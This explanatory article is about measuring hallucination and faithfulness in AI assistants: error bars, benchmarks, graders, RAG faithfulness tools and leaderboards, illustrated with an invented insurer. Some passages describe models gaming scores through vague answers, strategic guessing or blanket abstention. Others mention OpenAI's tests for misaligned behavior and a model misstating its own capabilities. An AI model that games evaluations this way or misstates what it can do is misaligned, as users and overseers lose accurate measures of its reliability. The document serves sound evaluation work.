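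Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic, treats the test questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The usual interval is then

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of questions. For the insurer it runs from 1.3% to 4.7%. The formula relies on an approximation that is poor for small tests and for rates near zero. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If there are no errors at all, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the product could never be wrong.

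Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 12 errors in 400 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. It extends further above the measured 3% than below because 3% is much closer to 0% than to 100%. An insurer that had promised its regulator a rate under 5% could not yet be confident of keeping that promise.

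When a test finds no errors, the rule of three estimates how high the true error rate could still be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so any rate up to about that size remains plausible. A model that makes no errors on 300 questions could still have an error rate of about 1%, and a vendor who wants to show a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 questions without an error. In the first RIKER study, GLM-4.5 invented nothing on the 11 or so probes in the smallest collection, but the exact calculation allows a rate as high as 24% for so few questions.

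Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions. To measure a rate of 3% to within one percentage point, the insurer needs about 1,100 questions, and to within half a point, about 4,500. Comparing two versions of the assistant can take fewer if both answer the same questions. Miller recommends calculating the difference question by question, because some questions are hard for both versions and subtracting the scores cancels the variation this causes. In one of his examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

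### Repeated and related questions

Asking 400 different questions gives a more precise estimate than asking 100 questions four times each, because an assistant that misreads a passage once will probably misread it again. Twelve wrong answers out of 400 might come from three questions that the assistant got wrong all four times. That amounts to three failures in 100 questions, which gives a Wilson interval of 1.0% to 8.5%, more than twice as wide as the interval for twelve failures in 400 different questions.

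Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this effect by giving 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating repeats as independent understates the variance by a factor of

1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*,

where *R* is the number of runs and *ρ* measures how alike the runs on one problem are, from 0 (no more alike than runs on different problems) to 1 (always the same). The median *ρ* was 0.74, so with five runs the variance was about four times as large as it seemed and the intervals were half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors in the ranking were too close to separate.

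These figures come from programming tasks at one setting for randomness, and *ρ* will differ for other products. In the CustomGPT.ai study, only 1% to 3% of outcomes changed between repeats, so the repeats added little information. But the published interval for CustomGPT.ai's violation rate, 9.0% to 28.7%, treats the 54 trials as independent. Counting each of the 18 questions once gives three violations and an interval of 5.8% to 39.2%. Google's product would have 18 violations in 18 questions and an interval of 82% to 100%, so the main difference between the two products remains.

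Repeating questions is worthwhile when new ones are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate that in their test a second run becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. A question from an expert will usually cost the insurer far more than that, though the insurer also has to grade each extra answer. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

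All this assumes that the insurer wants to know how its assistant will do on questions it has not tested. Keller and colleagues call this generalized accuracy and distinguish it from benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test. If the insurer has a fixed list of 100 questions that its assistant must get right, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, and the way to measure the rate on that list more precisely is to ask each question more times.

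Different questions about the same document can also fail together. In Miller's example, the reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for this grouping made the standard error, and so the width of the interval, about three times as large. Generated questions can have the same problem, since van Elburg and colleagues generated five from each document in most cases. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates intervals and significance tests from a table of each question's results, so a company does not have to program them.

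A confidence interval does not correct for test questions that differ from those users ask. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random sets of 165 from their generated questions and scored the keyword-assisted search on each. The search placed the right page among its top five results for at least 82% of the questions in every set, but for 53% of the 165 student questions that had a source.

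## Grading answers as true or false

Once the invented travel insurer has collected its assistant's answers, a grader has to decide which of them are true. This is easy when the right answer is one date or number that somebody has already written down. It is harder when an answer makes many claims, or when grading it takes expert judgment. (Grading faithfulness is a separate task.)

### Short answers

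OpenAI's SimpleQA became the standard test for short answers soon after its release in late 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced the test, which has 4,326 short questions on subjects from science to television. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut these to 1,000 more reliable questions, which the CustomGPT.ai researchers later used to compare three products. A language model compares each response with a reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

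Suppose the insurer applied the grader's detailed rules to the question "How soon must a customer report a theft to the police?", with "24 hours" as the reference answer. "Within a day" would be correct. "Probably 48 hours, but check your policy" would be incorrect, because the answer it gives is wrong despite the hedge. "Either 24 or 48 hours" would count as not attempted, so listing several guesses earns no credit.

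Under the original rules, a number had to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. An answer of 8,333 for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 counted as wrong because the reference answer was 8,282. Haas and colleagues now accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. They allow a margin of about 1% for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, but require an exact match for small counts. On the same 1,073 questions, adding these margins raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%.

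Half of the questions that Haas and colleagues removed from SimpleQA were repetitive. The set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example. The researchers dropped another 809 because the publishers of the source pages restrict how AI companies use their sites, and 637 to balance the topics and types of answer. They then removed 145 (12%) of the remaining 1,218, mostly because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The original set probably had a smaller share of such questions, because at several steps the researchers had favored questions that leading models got wrong. Good models will get a question wrong if its reference answer is faulty.

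The main score is the harmonic mean of two figures, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It simplifies to

2 × right ÷ (all questions + questions attempted).

In September 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6%, ahead of GPT-5 with 52.3%. Claude Opus 4 came seventh with 28.3%, because it attempted only 35.5% of the questions. The answers it gave were right 54% of the time, about as often as GPT-5's. It answered 16% of all questions wrongly, compared with 44% for each of the other two models.

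This score does little to discourage guessing. Attempting another question instead of declining to answer raises the score, on average, whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. That threshold was about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14% for Claude Opus 4.

Models with search tools answer nearly every question correctly, so the test is useful only for measuring what they can answer without search. Its questions are also obscure. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a short-answer test built from questions that interest many users, though it too keeps only those that are hard for models.

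A bigger problem for the insurer is that the grader ignores anything a response adds to the reference answer, unless the addition contradicts it. If the assistant replied "24 hours, and we pay within five working days", the grader would mark the reply correct even though the payment time is wrong. The 2024 paper left open whether models that improve on short answers also improve on long ones.

### Long answers, claim by claim

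To grade a long answer, evaluators usually split it into claims and check each one. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) was the first method to do this, according to *ElementCheck* (2026), a recent method of the same kind. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks the claims by searching the web, and most later work uses it.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, describe how SAFE works. A language model extracts claims that make sense on their own. For each claim it writes a search query and receives snippets of the pages that Google finds. It does this five times, taking the earlier results into account in each new query, and then decides whether the results support the claim. The score is

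supported claims ÷ claims checked.

The grades depend heavily on how the model extracts the claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) divides this work into four steps. The model selects what can be verified in a sentence, rewrites it to stand alone, identifies how its parts are related, and then splits it into claims. In the assistant's answer about the stolen suitcase, the rewriting step would turn "You can upload it on our website" into "Customers can upload the police report on the insurer's website." Identifying the relations matters when a sentence contains a condition. If a policy pays for lost cash only when it was in a hotel safe, separating "the policy pays for lost cash" from the condition turns a true sentence into a false claim.

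Some sentences make no claim that can be checked. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating every statement as verifiable can unfairly penalize a model for its examples and hypotheticals. *TriQua* (2026) also leaves out pure advice, such as "You should verify this." This rule suits an encyclopedia-style answer but could be a serious mistake for the insurer. Two of the assistant's four claims are phrased as instructions, including "Report the theft to the police within 48 hours." An extractor that applied the rule literally would drop both. The score would still be 50%, since one of the two remaining claims is true, but the wrong police deadline would no longer count as an error. The insurer should tell the extractor to treat instructions as statements about what the policy requires.

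A model can also raise its score by being vague. Suppose the assistant replied: "Report the theft to the police as soon as you can. Keep any documents. We may ask for more information. We will pay once we have approved your claim." All four claims are true, so the answer scores 100%, but the customer does not learn that there is a deadline. A second answer scores 80% because it gets the payment time wrong, even though it gives the correct deadline and correctly tells the customer to get a police report, send it in and upload it on the website.

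Fan and colleagues note that benchmarks of this type usually report recall as well, because making fewer and less informative claims can inflate the share that is correct. Recall is the share of the required facts that an answer includes. Suppose the insurer lists five such facts for a stolen suitcase: the customer must report the theft to the police, do so within 24 hours, send in the police report, upload it on the website, and expect payment within 20 working days. The vague answer then has a recall of 20% and the second answer 80%. The harmonic mean of recall and the share of correct claims is 33% for the vague answer and 80% for the second.

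A grader can count the facts an answer omits only if someone has listed the facts it should contain. An insurer can write such lists for its hundred most common questions, but nobody can write them for everything people ask a general chatbot. Without a list, the grader can check only the claims the answer makes.

Checking answers also takes a lot of work. *ElementCheck* points out that the number of things to verify grows quickly with the length of an answer, which forces a trade-off between precision and effort. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check about 120 claims in ten answers about research papers, which took about ten hours.

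### Conversations with cited sources

Search snippets are often enough to check facts that an encyclopedia would contain. But the evidence for a technical claim may be in a table or footnote that the snippet leaves out, so SAFE can reject a true claim. It can also accept a false claim when an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it. Fan and colleagues therefore built a grader that opens and reads the sources, including PDFs.

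The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim. For every subject except programming, the grader samples up to five claims from each answer. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist as cited or does not support what the model attributes to it. In one example, a model cited the right paper for its claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to that paper, SimpleQA's answers should not change over time.

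Under these rules, a true claim can still count as a hallucination. In the legal questions, a claim counts as one if its citation gives the wrong year or its source supports only part of it. The hallucination rate is therefore not the share of claims that are false.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader reads each whole answer and looks for software packages or functions that do not exist. The table shows results for the two models, both from late 2025, that Fan and colleagues tested with and without web search.

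| Subject | Share of | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | claims | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | claims | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | claims | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | answers | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

Fan and colleagues report that search lowered the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Each average combines three subjects graded by claim with one graded by answer. For the three graded by claim, the average fell from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2. The two small increases in the table, for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Opus on programming, could be due to chance.

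Search reduced models' citation errors more than their misreporting of what sources contain. On research papers, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues say this is partly because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. In a product that shows citations, a working link therefore does not guarantee that the source supports the claim.

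Hallucination rates rose in later turns for the three subjects with citations. Fan and colleagues argue that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes, which remain in the text it receives at each turn. In their check on research papers, between 4% and 20% of a model's incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. The figure was 4% for Opus 4.5, so repeated references can explain little of its rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because the model that wrote them was instructed to be specific. The rate fell in programming, probably because conversations narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function. The insurer should test conversations as long as those its customers have, because a test of single questions may give a rate that is too low or too high.

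### Panels of experts

A claim-by-claim check can miss when an answer presents satire as news or leaves out context the reader needs. Experts who read the whole answer can catch both problems. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organized a study of this kind with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from the participating broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers about the news on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context. The answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

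The journalists distinguished significant issues from less serious ones. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of any severity in 81% (EBU, 2025). Significant sourcing issues, which were missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, affected 31% of answers. Significant accuracy issues, which included invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

The 45% counts answers with a significant issue of any kind, so it is not a hallucination rate. At least 25% of all answers had a significant issue but no major accuracy problem. These answers make up more than half of the 45%, and their problem was usually sourcing. The 20% with major accuracy problems is closer to a hallucination rate per answer, although some sourcing errors are also false statements. In their report, the EBU and BBC single out answers that attribute an incorrect claim to a publisher.

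Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. It had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, while each of the other three assistants had one in less than 25%. Gemini's overall rate of significant issues was 76%, compared with an average of about 35% for the other three if each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers.

A panel's verdicts depend on who its members are. These journalists know the news better than most graders would, but they work for organizations that compete with AI assistants for readers and have an interest in how the assistants credit them. The figures also go out of date quickly. A BBC study published in February 2025 found significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news, and the comparable figure in the later EBU study was 37%. According to German broadcaster DW's page on the EBU study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU was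 looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### Error rates on user traffic

A company can grade the answers its chatbot gives to real users, whose conversations outsiders cannot normally see. OpenAI publishes such results in its system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany its models. The figures are hard to compare over time because OpenAI has changed how it selects the conversations.

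When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error rates in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major incorrect claim. For o3, the model it replaced, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. GPT-5 Thinking's two figures are surprisingly close given that its answers contained an average of 7.2 correct claims. If errors occurred independently at a rate of 4.5% per claim, about 29% of such answers would contain at least one error. The published rate per answer is much lower partly because it counts only major errors, and perhaps also because errors were concentrated in a few answers.

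The card for GPT-5.2 followed in December 2025. AIgazine, a news site, reports that OpenAI used an AI grader with web access and thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of answers. In the same test, GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of answers. Its error rate per claim was three-quarters lower than in August, but its rate per answer was 50% higher. The most likely explanation is a change in the prompts or the grading. A buyer can therefore reliably compare models only within one card.

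In 2026 OpenAI moved to a harder sample, conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged a factual error. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer. If the invented assistant went from 10 claims per answer with 4% wrong to 13 with 3% wrong, the share of answers with an error would fall only from 33.5% to 32.7%, assuming errors are independent.

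OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which a user flagged an error, and measures whether the model's new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures and finds that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. It warns that these rates are expected to be much higher than in ordinary use and should not be read as production rates.

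Such a sample also tends to make a new model look better than it is, because it consists of questions that older models got wrong. A new model that was no better overall would look like an improvement if it made its mistakes on different questions. The sample also includes only errors that users noticed, so it probably leaves out convincing false answers.

The GPT-5.6 card also describes a more representative sample. OpenAI randomly selected text conversations from ChatGPT users who allow it to use their data, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. One label is "fabricated facts", for which OpenAI reports a very low rate but says the grader has lower precision. The label is part of a set of tests that use the model's written reasoning to identify misaligned behavior. A wrong answer may therefore not be labelled if nothing in the reasoning suggests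 that the model made it up.

The most prominent recent figures, and the least explained, come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, which reports 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Artificial Analysis measured 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol on AA-Omniscience, where the rate is a share of the questions not answered correctly. OpenAI lists its own benchmark under alignment, and elsewhere on the page reports that Astra is a third as likely as Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which is about the ratio of 4.2 to 12.2. OpenAI does not say whether the two results come from the same test, but if they do, the 4.2% covers only Astra's claims about what it can do, not its other factual errors.

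The figure also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% within hours of the launch and later back to 4.2%. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. OpenAI explained the changes by saying that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and the run. That much noise could be as large as Astra's 4.2% rate.

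## Grading whether an answer keeps to the retrieved text

Grading faithfulness requires only the answer and the retrieved passages, so the invented travel insurer can grade its assistant's answers in real conversations as well as on test questions. The usual method checks the answer claim by claim. Other methods judge the answer as a whole, mark the words that the passages do not support, or check the citations. Many tools report a result called "faithfulness", but they do not all measure the same thing.

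### Counting the supported claims

Es, James and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method in *Ragas*, a set of automatic measures for RAG products that most people write as RAGAS. The grader is a language model. It first rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more short statements. It then reads the statements alongside the context, briefly explains whether the context supports each one, and ends with a yes or a no. The score is

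faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims.

Suppose a customer asks the invented assistant about a delayed suitcase, and the search retrieves this passage: "If your luggage arrives more than 12 hours late, we pay for essential items up to 300 euros. Keep the receipts and ask the airline to confirm the delay in writing. Send us both by post or through our website." The assistant answers: "You can claim if your luggage is more than 12 hours late. We pay up to 300 euros for essential items. Keep your receipts. Ask the airline to confirm the delay in writing. You can send us both documents through our website. You must claim within 30 days."

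The passage supports the first five claims, but the assistant invented the deadline, so the answer's faithfulness is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. If the grader had split the second sentence into two claims, one about what the insurer pays for and one about the limit, the score would have been 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. Scores are therefore comparable only when the same model splits the answers using the same instructions.

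Es and colleagues tested the method on 50 questions about recent events, each based on a Wikipedia page. ChatGPT answered every question twice, once with the page's introduction as context and once without it. Two people decided which answer was more faithful to the page, and the method gave that answer the higher score 95% of the time. ChatGPT agreed with the two people 72% of the time when asked to rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10, and 54% of the time when asked to pick the more faithful answer, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

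Splitting answers into claims clearly helped the model used in the test. But it is fairly easy to distinguish an answer based on a page from one written without it, and with only 50 comparisons, the true figure could be anywhere from about 85% to 98%. The test also did not check whether individual scores, such as 0.83, were right.

The formula is nevertheless widely used. *ragR* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, uses it, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines faithfulness the same way.

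The grader's instructions affect the score as much as the formula does. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a software vendor's guide, warns that graders tend to mark true statements as supported even when the retrieved text doesn't support them, so the instructions must forbid outside knowledge. They should also tell the grader to accept paraphrases, and to ignore statements such as "I could not find this in the documentation" so that it doesn't penalize the assistant for correctly declining to answer.

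An answer that only abstains then contains no claims, so the formula divides zero by zero. If the insurer's tool scores such answers as 1, an assistant that abstains on every question will get a perfect faithfulness score. The insurer should leave abstentions out of the average and report how many there were.

The grade also depends on how much of the context the grader sees at once. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), a study of systems that answer from text, images, audio and video, compares each statement with one document at a time because the full context was too long for the grader. If one of the insurer's documents sets the limit for a standard policy and another doubles it for a premium policy, a grader that works this way would mark the correct premium limit as unsupported, because working it out requires both documents.

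### Supported, or merely not contradicted

According to the *Faithfulness* page in the documentation for DeepEval, another popular testing library, a claim passes unless it contradicts a fact in the context. The passage about delayed luggage does not mention a deadline for claiming, so it does not contradict the invented 30-day deadline, and the assistant's answer scores 6 ÷ 6, or 1.00.

Users could easily miss this because an FAQ answer further down the same page says that a true claim absent from the retrieved text "still counts as unfaithful". Elsewhere, Confident AI, the company that makes DeepEval, also describes the measure as the share of claims that the context supports. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, the documentation of a version for another programming language, is clearer. Its formula adds the claims the grader cannot verify to the supported ones before dividing by the total.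 DeepEval has an option to penalize ambiguous claims, but it is off by default.

The two rules differ most when there is no context. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five ways of searching a collection of medical research abstracts. They asked GPT-4o mini the same 250 questions with each search method and once without retrieved text, then graded the answers with DeepEval. Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval and 0.978 without it.

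Bal and Puhan call the result an artifact, because an answer cannot contradict a context that does not exist. If DeepEval had required the context to support each claim, any answer that made a claim would have scored zero. Even under its actual rule, the score should have been exactly 1, so the grader presumably found a few contradictions with an empty context. Answer relevancy, which reflects how directly an answer addresses the question, did show the problem. It was 0.287 without retrieval and between 0.658 and 0.701 with it.

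The same rule weakens another of Bal and Puhan's conclusions, that telling the model to use only the retrieved passages suppressed hallucination. They base this on the scores of about 0.90, but a model that added unsupported facts to every answer could still have scored 0.90, as long as the additions did not contradict the passages. They also note that GPT-4o mini graded its own answers, which may have raised the scores.

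One advantage of a grader that counts only contradictions is that it does not penalize harmless additions, such as "Sorry to hear about your suitcase" or an explanation of what an airline is. But an invented deadline is among the worst things the insurer's assistant could add, so the insurer should use a grader that requires support from the retrieved text.

Other tools use the same name for other measures. In one DeepEval mode, a separate model called Jev rates the whole answer on three points: whether the context supports every claim, whether no claim contradicts the context, and how much of the answer the context supports. The score is the average of the three ratings, with the first counted twice. DataRobot, an AI software company, gives an answer 1 if the context fully supports it and 0 if not. The table shows the scores an error-free grader would give the six-claim answer. Jev's three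 ratings would be 0, 1 and 0.83.

| Tool | What it calls faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | supported claims ÷ all claims | 0.83 |
| DeepEval, default | claims not contradicted ÷ all claims | 1.00 |
| DeepEval, with Jev | weighted average of three judgments | 0.46 |
| DataRobot | 1 if the context supports the whole answer, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* compares the answer with the conversation history instead and rates it on five levels, from "Not At All" to "Completely Yes".

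Some tools do not check claims at all. Goswami, Zareei and colleagues (2026), in *A Tool for Anonymized Clinical Knowledge Retrieval and Speaker Interaction Analysis*, present a program that answers questions about transcripts of medical training sessions. It calculates faithfulness as

0.6 × embedding similarity + 0.4 × word overlap.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and two texts on the same subject usually have similar embeddings. Word overlap is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

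If the retrieved text says "Report the theft to the police within 24 hours," an answer that changes 24 to 48 shares seven of the nine distinct words in the two sentences. With an assumed embedding similarity of 0.95, it scores 0.88. The answer "You have one day to tell the police" is correct but shares only three of 13 words, and with an assumed similarity of 0.70, it scores 0.51. Changing one number can make an answer false while leaving nearly all its words and most of its meaning in place. Goswami and colleagues describe their measures as proxies aligned with RAGAS, but a buyer who saw only the word "faithfulness" on the screen could easily mistake the score for the RAGAS one.

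A buyer can find out which rule a vendor's tool uses by having it grade an answer that contains one invented claim the context does not mention. If the score stays at 1, the tool either counts only contradictions or missed the claim.

### Whether the answer addresses the request

The assistant would have scored 1.00 for faithfulness if it had answered the question about delayed luggage with "Keep your receipts". It would have scored the same by copying any other sentence from the context, even one that didn't answer the question.

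RAGAS therefore has a separate measure, answer relevance. The grader writes several questions the answer might be responding to, and the tool averages the similarity between their embeddings and the embedding of the customer's question. A complete, direct answer should produce questions close to the original, while "Keep your receipts" could answer many others. In the test by Es and colleagues, answer relevance agreed with human judgments 78% of the time, compared with 95% for faithfulness. They attribute the lower figure largely to the subtle differences between the answers.

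FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in December 2024, has 1,719 tasks. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. The first version used language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as graders, because a grader may favor answers from models in its own family. Each grader checks whether the response adequately addresses the request and whether the document supports all of it, and a response gets credit only if it passes both checks.

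"Keep your receipts" would fail because it does not address the request, and the six-claim answer would fail because of its deadline. Short, evasive answers are therefore less likely to raise this score than to raise the share of supported claims.

### Checking the citations

If a product cites its sources, a grader can check each claim against the passage cited for it, which is a narrower test than comparing the claim with the whole context. If the assistant gives the correct payment limit but cites a passage about lost passports, the claim is still faithful to the context, even though a customer who follows the citation will not find the limit there.

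Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced two widely used scores for how well citations support an answer in their ALCE benchmark (2023). Citation recall is the share of statements that the cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they accompany. If an answer contains four statements and the cited passages fully support three, its recall is 75%. If it contains five citations and only one is irrelevant, its precision is 80%.

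A company needs to measure both citation recall and citation precision. An assistant that attached every retrieved passage to every claim would have high recall, but customers would have to read all the passages to find the relevant one. It could have perfect precision if it cited a source only for its safest claim, but the rest of the answer would then have no evidence.

*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* combines precision and recall in a score called CiteF1, which also handles citations to images, audio and video. The paper's "precision" measures whether a claim's citations support it, which is closer to what Gao and colleagues call recall. Vendors that report citation precision should therefore say whether they count claims or citations.

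### Classifiers and Vectara's leaderboard

Checking claims one at a time with a large language model takes several steps and costs money for every answer. An entailment classifier is cheaper. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Developers train a fairly small model to recognize this relation, and it gives each pair of source and statement a score, typically between 0 and 1. MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett published in 2024, was about as accurate as GPT-4 in their tests at roughly a four-hundredth of the cost. An insurer could run such a classifier on every reply before the customer sees it. However, the classifier gives no reasons for its score, and if it reads a whole answer at once, the score does not show which claim is unsupported.

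The best-known classifier of this kind is HHEM, from Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. Since 2023 Vectara has used it to rank language models on a public leaderboard, whose current version it describes in *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. Each model receives a set of articles and an instruction to summarize them using only the information they contain. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The published rate is

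summaries scored below 0.5 ÷ summaries written.

Vectara uses the term "hallucination rate" for the share of summaries that are unfaithful to the source article, even if what they say is true. The rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarize, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized.

By 2025 the leading models' scores had become too close to tell apart, and Vectara replaced the articles. SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a summary of the project, describes the old set of articles.

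| | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000 | 7,731 |
| Length | short | up to 32,000 tokens |
| Subjects | mainly news | ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and technology |
| Lowest published rate | 0.7% (April 2025) | 3.3% (at launch, late 2025) |

The 0.7% rate on the old set comes from a copy of the results that Vectara published in April 2025 and amounts to about seven faulty summaries. The 3.3% rate was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, was at 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

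The rates rose because the test became harder. Vectara classes about half of the new articles as high complexity, such as a reference manual for an electronic device, and models made more errors on these and on longer articles. Vectara also changed the instructions, which now include "Do not infer," so a capable model may lose credit for drawing a correct conclusion from an article. This could partly explain why some strong reasoning models did badly, though Vectara does not test that explanation.

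None of these rates applies to the insurer's assistant, because its documents are different and because summarizing an article is easier in one respect, since the model is always given the right document.

Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It chose the articles and made the classifier, and its announcement ends by recommending HHEM and another of its products, the Vectara Hallucination Corrector, to companies that need to reduce hallucinations. Vectara offers an open version of HHEM, but the leaderboard uses the commercial one and the articles are not public. Keeping the articles private helps to keep them out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. These are reasons to look for independent tests of the classifier, though they don't show that the rankings are biased.

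### Giving the grader examples

Researchers at Vectara found limitations in existing methods for detecting hallucinations and introduced FaithJudge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. FaithJudge uses a language model as the grader and gives it examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other models' answers based on the same source text. If several models have confused two dates in an article, for example, the grader is given those mistakes before it grades the next model's summary.

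They report that this substantially improves the grading, but it requires people to mark errors in several answers for each source. The insurer could do so for its 50 most important questions and use the examples to grade every new version of the assistant. It could not use them for questions that nobody had annotated, so it would need another method for everyday traffic.

Vectara runs a second leaderboard with FaithJudge, which covers answering questions and describing data as well as summarizing. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for 12 selected models, from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. Within one year, Vectara published best rates of 0.7%, 3.3% and 6.3%, using different documents, models and graders.

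### Marking the unsupported words

A grader can mark the spans of text that the context does not support, instead of giving the answer a score. In the assistant's answer about delayed luggage, the grader would mark "within 30 days". An editor can then see what to remove, and developers can use the marked answers to train automatic detectors. RAGTruth, a widely used collection that Niu, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, consists of answers in which people marked these spans.

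Human annotators miss many hallucinations. When reviewers rechecked 408 of the RAGTruth answers, the number of spans marked as hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then rechecked the whole test set of 2,675 answers in *RT4CHART* and found 1.68 times as many answers with at least one hallucination as the original annotators had.

Many of the new spans mark small departures from the source. One source reported that 100 people had fallen ill, 95 passengers and five crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another source named a plaintiff as Joe Doe, and the model changed this to the more familiar John Doe. The largest group, at 39%, was generalizations that went beyond the source. In another 18%, the model turned a tentative inference into a fact.

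If a detector correctly marks an error that the annotators missed, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. Developers who choose the detector with the fewest false alarms may therefore choose one that misses the same errors as the annotators.

### RT4CHART

Yu and colleagues built RT4CHART to find these errors and show the evidence for each verdict. One of their examples is about a free trial. According to the context, only new users who verify their identity are eligible, the trial lasts 14 days, and eligible users may ask for one seven-day extension. According to the answer, the policy applies to everyone, verification is unnecessary, the trial lasts 14 days, verified new users can get a seven-day extension, and the trial includes priority email support.

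The program works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims. It does not see the context at this stage, so the context cannot influence how it words them.
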